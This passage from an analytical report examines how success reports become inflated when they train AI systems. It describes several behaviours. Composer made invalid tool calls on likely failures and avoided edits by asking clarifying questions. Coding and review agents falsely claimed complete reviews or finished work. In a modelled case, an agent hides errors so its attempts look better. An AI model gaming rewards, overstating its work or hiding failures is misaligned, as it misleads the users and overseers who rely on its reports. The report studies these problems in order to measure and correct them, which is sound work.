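The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The acceptance rate rose because the model showed fewer unwanted suggestions, which is a real improvement for the user. Acceptance measures this improvement well, since an unwanted suggestion interrupts the user whether or not its code is correct, but it is weaker evidence that the code works.

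Cursor's larger model, Composer, writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that can release a new version every five hours. Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These gains are modest, but whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of its quality than whether a user accepted it.

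Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. It sometimes has to call a tool, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

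With both tricks, the model changed which attempts users rated, so the failures dropped out of the data without any user having to give a false rating. Ukrainian units that upload only their successful strikes similarly leave failures out of the data, though they do it by choice.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model trains on real users. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, but real users will notice that their work isn't done. This is a good argument, at least in programming, where a user who runs the code may discover a mistake within minutes. Users also know what they wanted, which a paid rater can only guess, and they bring problems that no test designer thought of. The argument is weaker for a security flaw that nobody notices, and it fails for flattery, because users who enjoy it have little reason to complain.

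Most of Composer's feedback now arrives within an hour of an edit. As the model takes on longer tasks, Cursor expects fewer but clearer reactions, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

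## Operators, developers and paid raters as reporters

Programmers who use an AI tool at work usually do each task only once, with or without the tool, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. This makes it harder for them to judge whether the tool helps, even though they should be among the best judges because they know what they want from it and can run the code it writes.

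### Developers judging their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well developers make this comparison in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After each task, they reported how long it had taken, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

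| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers, before each task | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80.

The measured figure also depends on the developers' own reports, because they supplied the completion times, but other ways of measuring the outcome gave a similar slowdown. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They could report how long a task took, but they misjudged how that compared with the time it would have taken under the other condition. Assigning tasks by coin flip made it possible to estimate that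 difference.

Money doesn't explain the error. METR paid the developers $150 an hour whatever they concluded. It offered the outside experts up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast, yet their forecasts were further off. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.

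The misjudgement probably also caused some of the slowdown. Developers who were allowed to use AI did not have to, so anyone who had noticed the lost time could have stopped. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes. Like a learner trained on inflated labels, the developers repeated an action because it seemed to work.

People can also underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which developers estimated their gain at about 35%, less than the actual figure. Less experienced developers benefited most. The paper contrasts well-defined tasks like those in the experiment with work on large, familiar projects.

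Sixteen developers are also a small sample. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed such developers down on average. It finds the data compatible with large effects in either direction if the trial were repeated elsewhere.

### Later measurements of AI's help

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, and METR (2026) reports the results for ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

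| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures, because the missing data left out AI's successes rather than its failures. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

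Developers did have some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% over those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that holds up, a developer's forecasts could help in choosing between tasks even when every forecast is too optimistic.

Models have improved a great deal since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, and because no group worked without AI, it measures the difference between the two models rather than the total benefit of using one.

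Self-reports have risen as well, and they still look too high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI in early 2026. The median estimates were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that were hardly worth doing before. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

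Such answers can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the tools. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. Better tools are unlikely to have reduced the real savings that much, so the respondents or their standards probably changed.

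### Counting code instead of asking

An employer might avoid relying on opinions by counting the code that developers produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools at different times. After a firm adopted AI agents, which can carry out long tasks semi-autonomously, its developers added 30% more lines of code. The number of completed tasks and projects rose only slightly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Much of the extra code had to wait for human reviewers, who asked for more revisions. Lines of code are an independent record of activity, but they overstate how much work was completed.

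The same problem affects claims about the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this would make each researcher more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

A broader measure also suggests a large effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses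 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

A company may have reason to overstate or understate such figures, since a large speed-up impresses customers and investors, while a small one makes the same model look less dangerous. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that accurate answers of this kind are hard to get.

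Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that perceived effects were largely positive, while objective or statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones. The studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, so the difference can't be reduced to a single ratio.

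Developers' estimates of time saved are rarely used as training labels, but their acceptance of suggested code is. According to *AIDev* (2026), the share of suggestions that programmers accept is a better predictor of how productive they feel than crude measures of output are. A model trained on acceptance may therefore learn partly to make programmers feel productive, and in METR's first trial that feeling was a poor guide to their speed.

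### Operators who score robots

An operator's verdict on a robot's attempt often goes straight into training, as with Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding robot. Operators can also produce labels without giving a verdict. In a method called DAgger, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the robot trains on the correction. *Mulligan* (2026) notes that these takeovers could double as failure labels, but it evaluates the robot in separate trials. A nervous operator who takes over early would record a failure even when the robot might have recovered.

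Operators often work for the team that built the robot and may hope its newest version wins. Robotics researchers increasingly guard against this by hiding which version is running. In *Mulligan*, the operator places the objects according to a diagram, every version starts from the same placement, and the versions' code names change each time. *RoboArena* (2025) also hides from its evaluators which policies they are scoring. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) does the same and adds breaks to limit fatigue. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) has a person score partial progress as well as success, which keeps some of the information lost in a score of 1 or 0.

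Blind scoring makes any leniency uniform across versions, but it doesn't make operators strict or show how biased they would have been without it. It also helps little when one policy is collecting its own training data, because the operator knows which policy is running.

The person running the test can change the outcome as well as the label. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), three groups of testers ran the same two tasks, and success rates varied considerably with how the testers picked and placed the objects. The paper reports that a measured success rate can swing from 0% to 100% between runs with the same model, task and props. A tester who has learned where the robot grasps best may put the object there and truthfully record a success.

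In the reported-rate formula, this raises *p*, the true success rate, and leaves both error rates at zero. Independent reviewers who watched the video would agree with every label, as they did in the endoscope trials, but the robot would still do worse in an ordinary kitchen. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) therefore recommends that the people who demonstrate a task to the robot should not also evaluate it, since they know how to arrange the scene for success. It also advises researchers to define success before the trials.

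The size of the operators' bias is unknown for tasks like folding a shirt neatly, where success is harder to judge than it was with the endoscope.

### Silence counted as a solved case

Vendors who charge per resolution earn more when a customer's silence counts as success, as it does under Intercom's "soft" definition. The table shows what this could hide in 100 invented conversations. The customer confirms that the problem is gone in 40 of them and falls silent in the other 60.

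| Silent customers whose problem was solved | Marked solved | Really solved | Overclaim ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 60 | 100 | 94 | 1.06 |
| 30 of 60 | 100 | 70 | 1.43 |
| 6 of 60 | 100 | 46 | 2.17 |

The firm would report the same number in all three cases, and the vendor would send the same bill.

Repeat contact is a partly independent measure because the customer decides whether to come back. The 28.9% that Stoianov and colleagues recorded could overstate false resolutions, but it could also understate them, because some customers with unsolved problems will have given up or come back after the 48-hour window.

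Returning customers also cause the kind of double counting that inflated combat claims. Someone who asks three times about one missing refund, and stops replying each time, can leave three tickets marked "solved". Suppose that 28.9% of all tickets, including repeat ones, lead to another about the same problem. The average problem then produces about 1.4 tickets (1 ÷ (1 − 0.289)). Even if the firm eventually solved every problem, it would claim about 1.4 resolutions for each one.

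Closure rates and vendors' own figures can't show whether a customer's problem was solved, so the size of the overstatement in customer service is unknown.

### Paid raters

Paid raters usually earn the same whichever reply they prefer, so they have no direct reason to overstate success. But if they are paid per item, they earn more by working faster. A rater who earns $1 per comparison makes $10 an hour by spending six minutes on each and $30 by spending two.

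The damage depends on how the rater saves time. Suppose careful raters would choose the better of two replies 80% of the time, but a share *h* of the comparisons get no careful reading. If raters choose at random in those cases, the better reply wins with probability

0.8(1 − *h*) + 0.5*h*

which stays above one-half unless nobody reads anything. If they instead choose the longer reply, and the worse reply is longer, the better one wins with probability 0.8(1 − *h*). This falls below one-half once *h* exceeds 37.5%. Random haste only weakens the signal, but a shared shortcut can reverse it.

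Companies can check for careless work by giving the same comparison to several people. If two raters are each right 82% of the time and err independently, they agree on about 70% of comparisons. But two raters who always pick the longer reply also agree every time, so high agreement doesn't prove accuracy. If a company pays or keeps raters according to how often they match the majority, a rater who reports an error that most would miss risks losing pay or work.

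Raters can save time by asking a chatbot for the answer. The company then records the chatbot's answer as a human judgment. Raters who use the same chatbot will tend to agree, and the company may take their agreement as a sign of careful work.

Some raters may care how the model turns out and misreport their scores to influence it. Suppose the reward is the average of ten raters' scores out of 10. Nine raters give a reply 5, and the tenth thinks it deserves 7. An honest score makes the average 5.2, but a score of 10 raises it to 5.5, closer to what the tenth rater wants. A rater who wants a more cautious model could likewise score bold replies too low, so strategic rating doesn't necessarily inflate scores overall. Economists study how to remove the incentive to misreport in mechanism design, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes in its chapter on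 human feedback.

No one knows how much raters distort the ratings that train commercial models by rushing, using chatbots or answering strategically. Measuring this would require checking their answers against independently established correct answers and recording what each rater stood to gain.

### Which causes carry over from combat

| Cause in combat | Where it recurs | Where it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
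| Partial sight | Developers can't see how long the task would have taken without AI, and support operators can't see the refund | Robot operators usually watch the whole attempt |
| Several claims for one success | Repeat tickets about the same problem | A robot trial normally gets one label |
| Reward for success | Vendors who charge per resolution | Raters earn the same whichever reply they choose |
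| Pressure as reports move up | Company-wide figures for code written or tickets closed | An operator's label can go straight into training |

Of the causes of inflated combat claims, a partial view of the results applies best to these groups. The developers in METR's study had little to gain from overstating AI's help, yet they thought it sped them up when it slowed them down. But a partial view doesn't always make reports too optimistic. The students who graded disaster damage rated it too high or too low depending on the pictures, and some developers have underestimated their gains from AI. Combat claims were consistently optimistic only because reporters also double counted or had a stake in the result, and among these groups only the customer service vendors clearly have both problems.

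Combat crews and their headquarters also had far less chance to check an outcome than most of these groups do. A shop can ask the bank about a refund the next day, and a robotics team can replay the video.

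## When the trained system influences the report

In most of the calculations so far, the reporter's false-positive rate was fixed. For example, an operator passed 30% of failed tickets, and training the assistant did not change that. But people often judge an AI system's work from material the system produced, such as a reply, a log or a summary. When training changes that material, it can also change how often people mistake a failure for a success.

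Air combat had no equivalent. A damaged bomber did not trail more smoke because British pilots tended to claim bombers that smoked.

### How training can raise the error rate

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The agent works for an hour and writes a summary. The developer doesn't have time to read every change, so they approve or reject the work based on the summary, and their decision becomes the outcome label.

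Suppose also that the agent really fixes half of such faults, and that developers approve 95% of the real fixes. How many failures they approve depends on the summary. If it admits that the agent never reproduced the fault, they approve 20% of failures. If it confidently explains the cause, the repair and the passing tests, they approve 70%. The reported-rate formula then gives these approval rates:

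| Agent | Faults really fixed | False-positive rate | Work approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Better at fixing | 60% | 20% | 65% |
| Better at convincing | 50% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Better at both | 60% | 70% | 85% |

Fixing ten more faults in every hundred raises approval by 7.5 points, while writing the convincing summary raises it by 25. Training therefore pushes the agent much harder towards the summary. The reward for real work also shrinks as the summaries improve. Once the agent writes the convincing summary, the ten extra fixes add only 2.5 points, because developers already approve most of the failures.

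This is worst on hard tasks, where the true success rate *p* is low, because persuasion raises the approval rate most there. The approval rate is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*, so a small increase in the false-positive rate *a* raises it by 1 − *p* times that increase. A small increase in *p* raises it by 1 − *a* − *b* times that increase.

The agent need not intend to deceive. It produces summaries of many kinds, and training reinforces the ones that developers approved. The developers would see their approval rate rise and might reasonably conclude that the agent was getting better at fixing faults. If they had measured their own error rate before training, that figure would now be far too low.

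### Deceptive inflation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, the agent sees everything that happens, but the human sees only part of it, such as a log file. The human guesses the rest and rates each attempt by the value they expect it to have. Ordinary RLHF treats these ratings as accurate, so it trains the policy to make its attempts look as good as possible.

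Every attempt then has a true value and an apparent one. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is the attempt's overestimation error, and if it is lower, the difference is its underestimation error. Averaged over many attempts,

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with another policy, if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher.

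One of the paper's examples is an agent that installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. The numbers here are invented. An attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and a success is worth 10 and leaves a message in the log. A failure is worth −10 if the error is visible and −12 if it is hidden, because nobody knows the system needs repair. Not trying is worth 0. An empty log can mean that the agent didn't try or that it hid an error. The user thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid an error when the log is empty, so they value an empty log at 0.25 × (−12) = −3.

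| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 | 2 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 |

Leaving errors visible is the best policy, but hiding them looks more than twice as good to the user. The average overestimation error is 3.6. The user isn't especially gullible, and hiding errors would still look better unless they were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

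Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training settles on a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better, the policy must show deceptive inflation or a second fault, *overjustification*. (The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the human sees.) The equation above shows why. If the apparent value has risen and the true value has fallen, either the overestimation error has grown or the underestimation error has shrunk. The second case is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to display its good work, like a student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's results.

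The inflation also depends on the user not knowing how the agent behaves. A user who knew that this agent always tried, and always hid its errors, would treat every empty log as a failure and rate it correctly. But training keeps changing the agent, so past experience of it can quickly go out of date.

The model leaves out the written summary, so its agent can hide an error but can't tell the user that the installation worked. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of such a claim but set it aside, though coding agents now routinely end a task with one.

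### A disputed experiment on human judges

Another 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues), looked for the effect in people. It used models with about seven billion parameters, which are very weak by current standards. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students to judge output from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, so they had no reason to approve wrong answers or faulty programs.

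The false-positive rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

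People approved more of the output after training, but its correctness barely improved. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

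These results are now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The version on ICLR's blog makes clear that they do not dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. A commenter on a forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, writes that Wen still considers the set-up realistic. The table is best read as an illustration of what such an effect would look like, not as a measurement of its size.

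### Reviews that skipped files

Recent studies look at the agents' own reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five jobs in which an agent has to review a collection of files. The jobs include a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. In every job the files fit within the model's context window, so the agent could have read them all.

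The researchers recorded each command and worked out which files' contents the agent had seen. They leniently counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else. They also asked the agents to say what their reviews had covered. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of opened files.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and in 366 of them the agent opened every file. The other 774 reviews were incomplete:

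- In 409 (52.8%), the agent falsely stated that it had reviewed everything.
- In 213 (27.5%), it did not mention the gap.
- In 152 (19.6%), it admitted the gap.

If a complete review counts as a success, these reports have a false-positive rate of 52.8%. The rate rises to 80.4% if the reader assumes a review is complete unless the agent says otherwise, much as some support operators count silent customers as satisfied.

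The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but in another 54 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. More capable models from the same company were not noticeably more honest about incomplete work.

In another 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation, in which an agent hands parts of the job to other agents. Requiring delegation produced more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

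Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each run's files to check whether a false claim of completeness hid anything important.

| What the agent reported | Chances to find a defect | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Had opened every file | 1,055 | 32% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 1,237 | 58% |
| Did not mention the gap | 650 | 42% |
| Admitted the gap | 478 | 77% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but someone reading their reports would know to look further, unlike a reader who believed a false claim of completeness.

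The percentages probably don't apply to ordinary reviews. The researchers developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, scattered collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming.

### Reports from real programming work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that developers had with coding agents while working on public software projects. It compared 435 sampled reports with records of what the agents had done and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

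To see what kinds of claims these were, Yang and colleagues examined a separate collection of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. The rest included wrong counts, unproven explanations, and real work that the agent credited to the wrong file or version.

The 69.3% is a share of admitted errors, so it doesn't mean that agents overstate success in 69% of their reports. It may also be too high as a share of all errors, because users will complain when a program still crashes but have little reason to challenge an overly modest report about one that works.

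In the paper's cases, the agent had usually done some real work and then overstated the result. One agent had to repair a program that couldn't find its database tables. It added instructions to create the tables and told the user that they would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the agent's new code discarded any instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place.

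The second developer noticed because the original request still showed conflicts. A system that recorded the developer's first reaction to "Done" might have stored a success. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a challenged claim.

### Agents that judge their own success

In two other studies, agents worked towards a goal and decided whether they had reached it. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or passing them from one hand to the other. The agent saw camera images and the robot's readings, and at the end it could declare success or failure. A hidden program checked the real result. The researchers analysed in detail the claims of three systems, two of which used Claude Opus 5 with different control software.

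In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop computer tasks. The agent outscored the human reference on this benchmark. It could end a run by reporting completion or failure.

The last column of the table gives *J*, the second percentage minus the first, which measures how well the claims separate successes from failures.

| Agent | Failures claimed as successes | Successes claimed as successes | *J* |
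|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, robot | 3 of 20 (15%) | 54 of 55 (98%) | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the researchers' software, robot | 13 of 38 (34%) | 36 of 37 (97%) | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code, robot | 11 of 41 (27%) | 30 of 34 (88%) | 0.61 |
| qwen3.7-plus, desktop | 64 of 71 (90%) | 267 of 290 (92%) | 0.02 |

The robot figures understate how often the agents were wrong when they gave a verdict, because many failed attempts hit a limit on time or commands before the agent gave one. Among the failures with a verdict, GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of 17, and the two Opus systems claimed it in nearly half (13 of 27 and 11 of 23).

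The desktop agent never declared a failure. Six of its other seven failed runs reached the step limit, and a content filter stopped the seventh. Its claims are therefore almost uninformative. A claim of success raises the chance that it succeeded only from 80.3% to 80.7%. A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved only 32.1% of the same tasks, but 44.9% of its completion claims were correct, so its claims were more informative.

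This problem is hard to see in the overclaim ratio. The desktop agent's ratio was only 1.14 (331 claimed successes against 290 actual ones) because the agent rarely failed. Kumar and colleagues counted a task as failed if it scored below 0.99 out of 1, so some of the 64 false claims may describe work that was nearly finished.

The agent's written reasoning often showed signs of trouble. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported completion. Phrases suggesting difficulty or a change of approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs, but also in 131 of the 290 successful ones. When the same model was asked in a separate step, before the work began, whether a task was possible, it refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was deceiving users strategically.

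### Whether training caused the overclaiming

These four studies tested finished models. They measured how far the agents' claims differed from the records, but did not train any model on approved reports to see whether its claims became less accurate, so they can't show that such training caused the overclaiming.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have led the agent to overstate its work. Graders may give higher marks when an agent claims its work is complete than when it admits a gap, in which case training penalises honesty. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then have earned the same reward, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues present both as possible interpretations and do not test them. Yang and colleagues also treat the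 influence of training as an open question.

Other work shows that training can produce false assurances. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what software tools will output. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The remedy may have been too narrow, or the graders may have been only part of the cause.

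Imitation could also explain some of the overclaiming. Language models first learn to write from human text, and people describing a finished job seldom mention what they didn't check. A model could pick up this habit before anyone rates its reports. Comparing the same model's claims before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the effect of imitation from the effect of reward.

Plain misjudgment probably explains many of the robot agents' errors, because camera images may not show whether an object is quite in place. It can also explain why the three systems claimed success on 27 of 99 failures but reported failure on only 2 of 126 successes. As with the airfields that German intelligence wrongly wrote off, checking stops after a false success, while further checking can correct a false failure. Even unbiased judgment would therefore leave more false successes than false failures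 in the final reports.

Misjudgment is a weaker explanation for the OverclaimBench results, because an agent's record shows which files it opened. But the agent could lose track during a long job, or rely on a summary from another agent it had delegated part of the work to.

Instructions can also be unclear. An agent asked to review a project may not need to open every file, and a sensible reviewer might search for the risky parts instead. This could excuse some of the 213 reports that didn't mention the gap, although the agents had been asked to explain their coverage. It doesn't excuse the 409 reports that falsely claimed a complete review.

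A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for approved reports and the other for checked results, and then compare their false claims. Wen and colleagues ran roughly this test in 2024 and found that a model rewarded for true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. But the paper's training code is in dispute, so this comparison can't settle the question.

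### When success is visible in the finished work

A convincing account should matter less if the person judging can see the result. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this in a small pilot. An agent repeatedly edited a web service's sign-up page to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. It could not see the simulation, and after each edit it said whether the page had improved.

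The agent claimed an improvement after each of its 54 edits, but 56% of them brought no gain. In one run, its first three edits raised the number of sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added testimonials and other features common in marketing advice, and the number fell to 91. The agent described all six as improvements. It had no way of knowing how the simulated users would respond, so these false claims are better evidence of overconfidence than of dishonesty.

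Park and Choi also gave a stronger model the full page, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and told it to reject any edit that lacked good evidence. In a second task they replaced the hidden goal with five requirements that anyone could check on the page, such as an email box and between 40 and 80 words of text. The table shows, for each evaluator, the share of accepted edits that brought no real gain.

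| Who decided whether to accept the edit | Hidden goal | Visible requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that made it | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The separate, stronger model | 0.44 | 0.00 |

When success depended on the hidden users, the separate judge accepted many useless or harmful edits and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It had the full page but no information about which details mattered. Once the requirements were visible, it made neither kind of mistake. This fits the endoscope trials, where success was just as easy to see.

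The figures are averages of only three runs of six edits each, and the requirements were unusually simple. The useless edits in the second task were also mostly harmless additions to a page that already met all five requirements.

The agent's reports were unreliable even though its results were visible. It could have checked its page against the list of requirements, but it kept claiming improvements when there was nothing left to improve. The judge avoided these errors by comparing the page with the requirements and ignoring the agent's enthusiastic claims. An easily checked result would not help a developer who reads only the agent's summary.

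## Correcting reports and making honesty pay

A shop that can't check every ticket can check some of them and use the results to correct its figures for the rest. It can also discourage false reports by changing what operators gain from them. Correction works whatever caused the inflation, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked reports are false. Incentives can improve the reports themselves, but only when reporters know or suspect that a claim is false.

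### Working back to the true rate

Solving the reported-rate formula for the true success rate *p*, with *a* as the false-positive rate and *b* as the false-negative rate, gives

*p* = (reported success rate − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

In the earlier example, assuring the customer had a reported success rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 50%, and linking to the bank's record had a reported success rate of 62% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Operators missed no successes. The formula recovers true success rates of 40% for assuring the customer and 60% for linking to the record, so the better reply ranks first again.

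This works only if the shop measures the error rates separately for each kind of reply. Suppose it uses each reply equally often and measures one false-positive rate for both. Of every 100 links, 40 fail and operators pass 2 of those failures. Of every 100 assurances, 60 fail and operators pass 30 of those. Operators therefore pass 32 of the 100 failures, a combined rate of 32%.

| Reply | Reported | Corrected with its own error rate | Corrected with the combined rate |
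|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the bank's record | 62% | 60% | 44% |
| Assurance | 70% | 40% | 56% |

The combined rate gives the right average, 50%, but still ranks the worse reply first. Dividing every British claim from September 1940 by the same number likewise gave the right total but credited the wrong pilots.

The division also magnifies mistakes in the estimated error rates, especially when *J* (1 − *a* − *b*) is small. Suppose the true success rate is 50% and the shop overestimates *a* by two points. The corrected rate is then about two points too low if *J* is 0.5, and more than 12 points too low if *J* is 0.1.

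A learner can sometimes correct biased labels without any audit, but only by assuming something about the truth. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, consider labellers who try to be accurate but are biased against one group. They assume that the true labels meet some standard of fairness, for example that both groups deserve acceptance equally often. Their program trains a classifier and checks whether it meets the standard. If the classifier accepts too few people from one group, the program gives more weight to that group's accepted examples and trains again. The shop would have to assume something similar, such as that confident and hesitant replies solve the same share of problems, but it wants to find out from the training whether they do.

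### Estimating from a random sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap, unreliable judgments with a few accurate ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for predictions from machine-learning models, but the same arithmetic works for people's reports:

estimate = average of all reports − average error in the audited sample

The error is the report minus the truth, so it is 1 for a false success, −1 for a false failure and 0 for a correct report.

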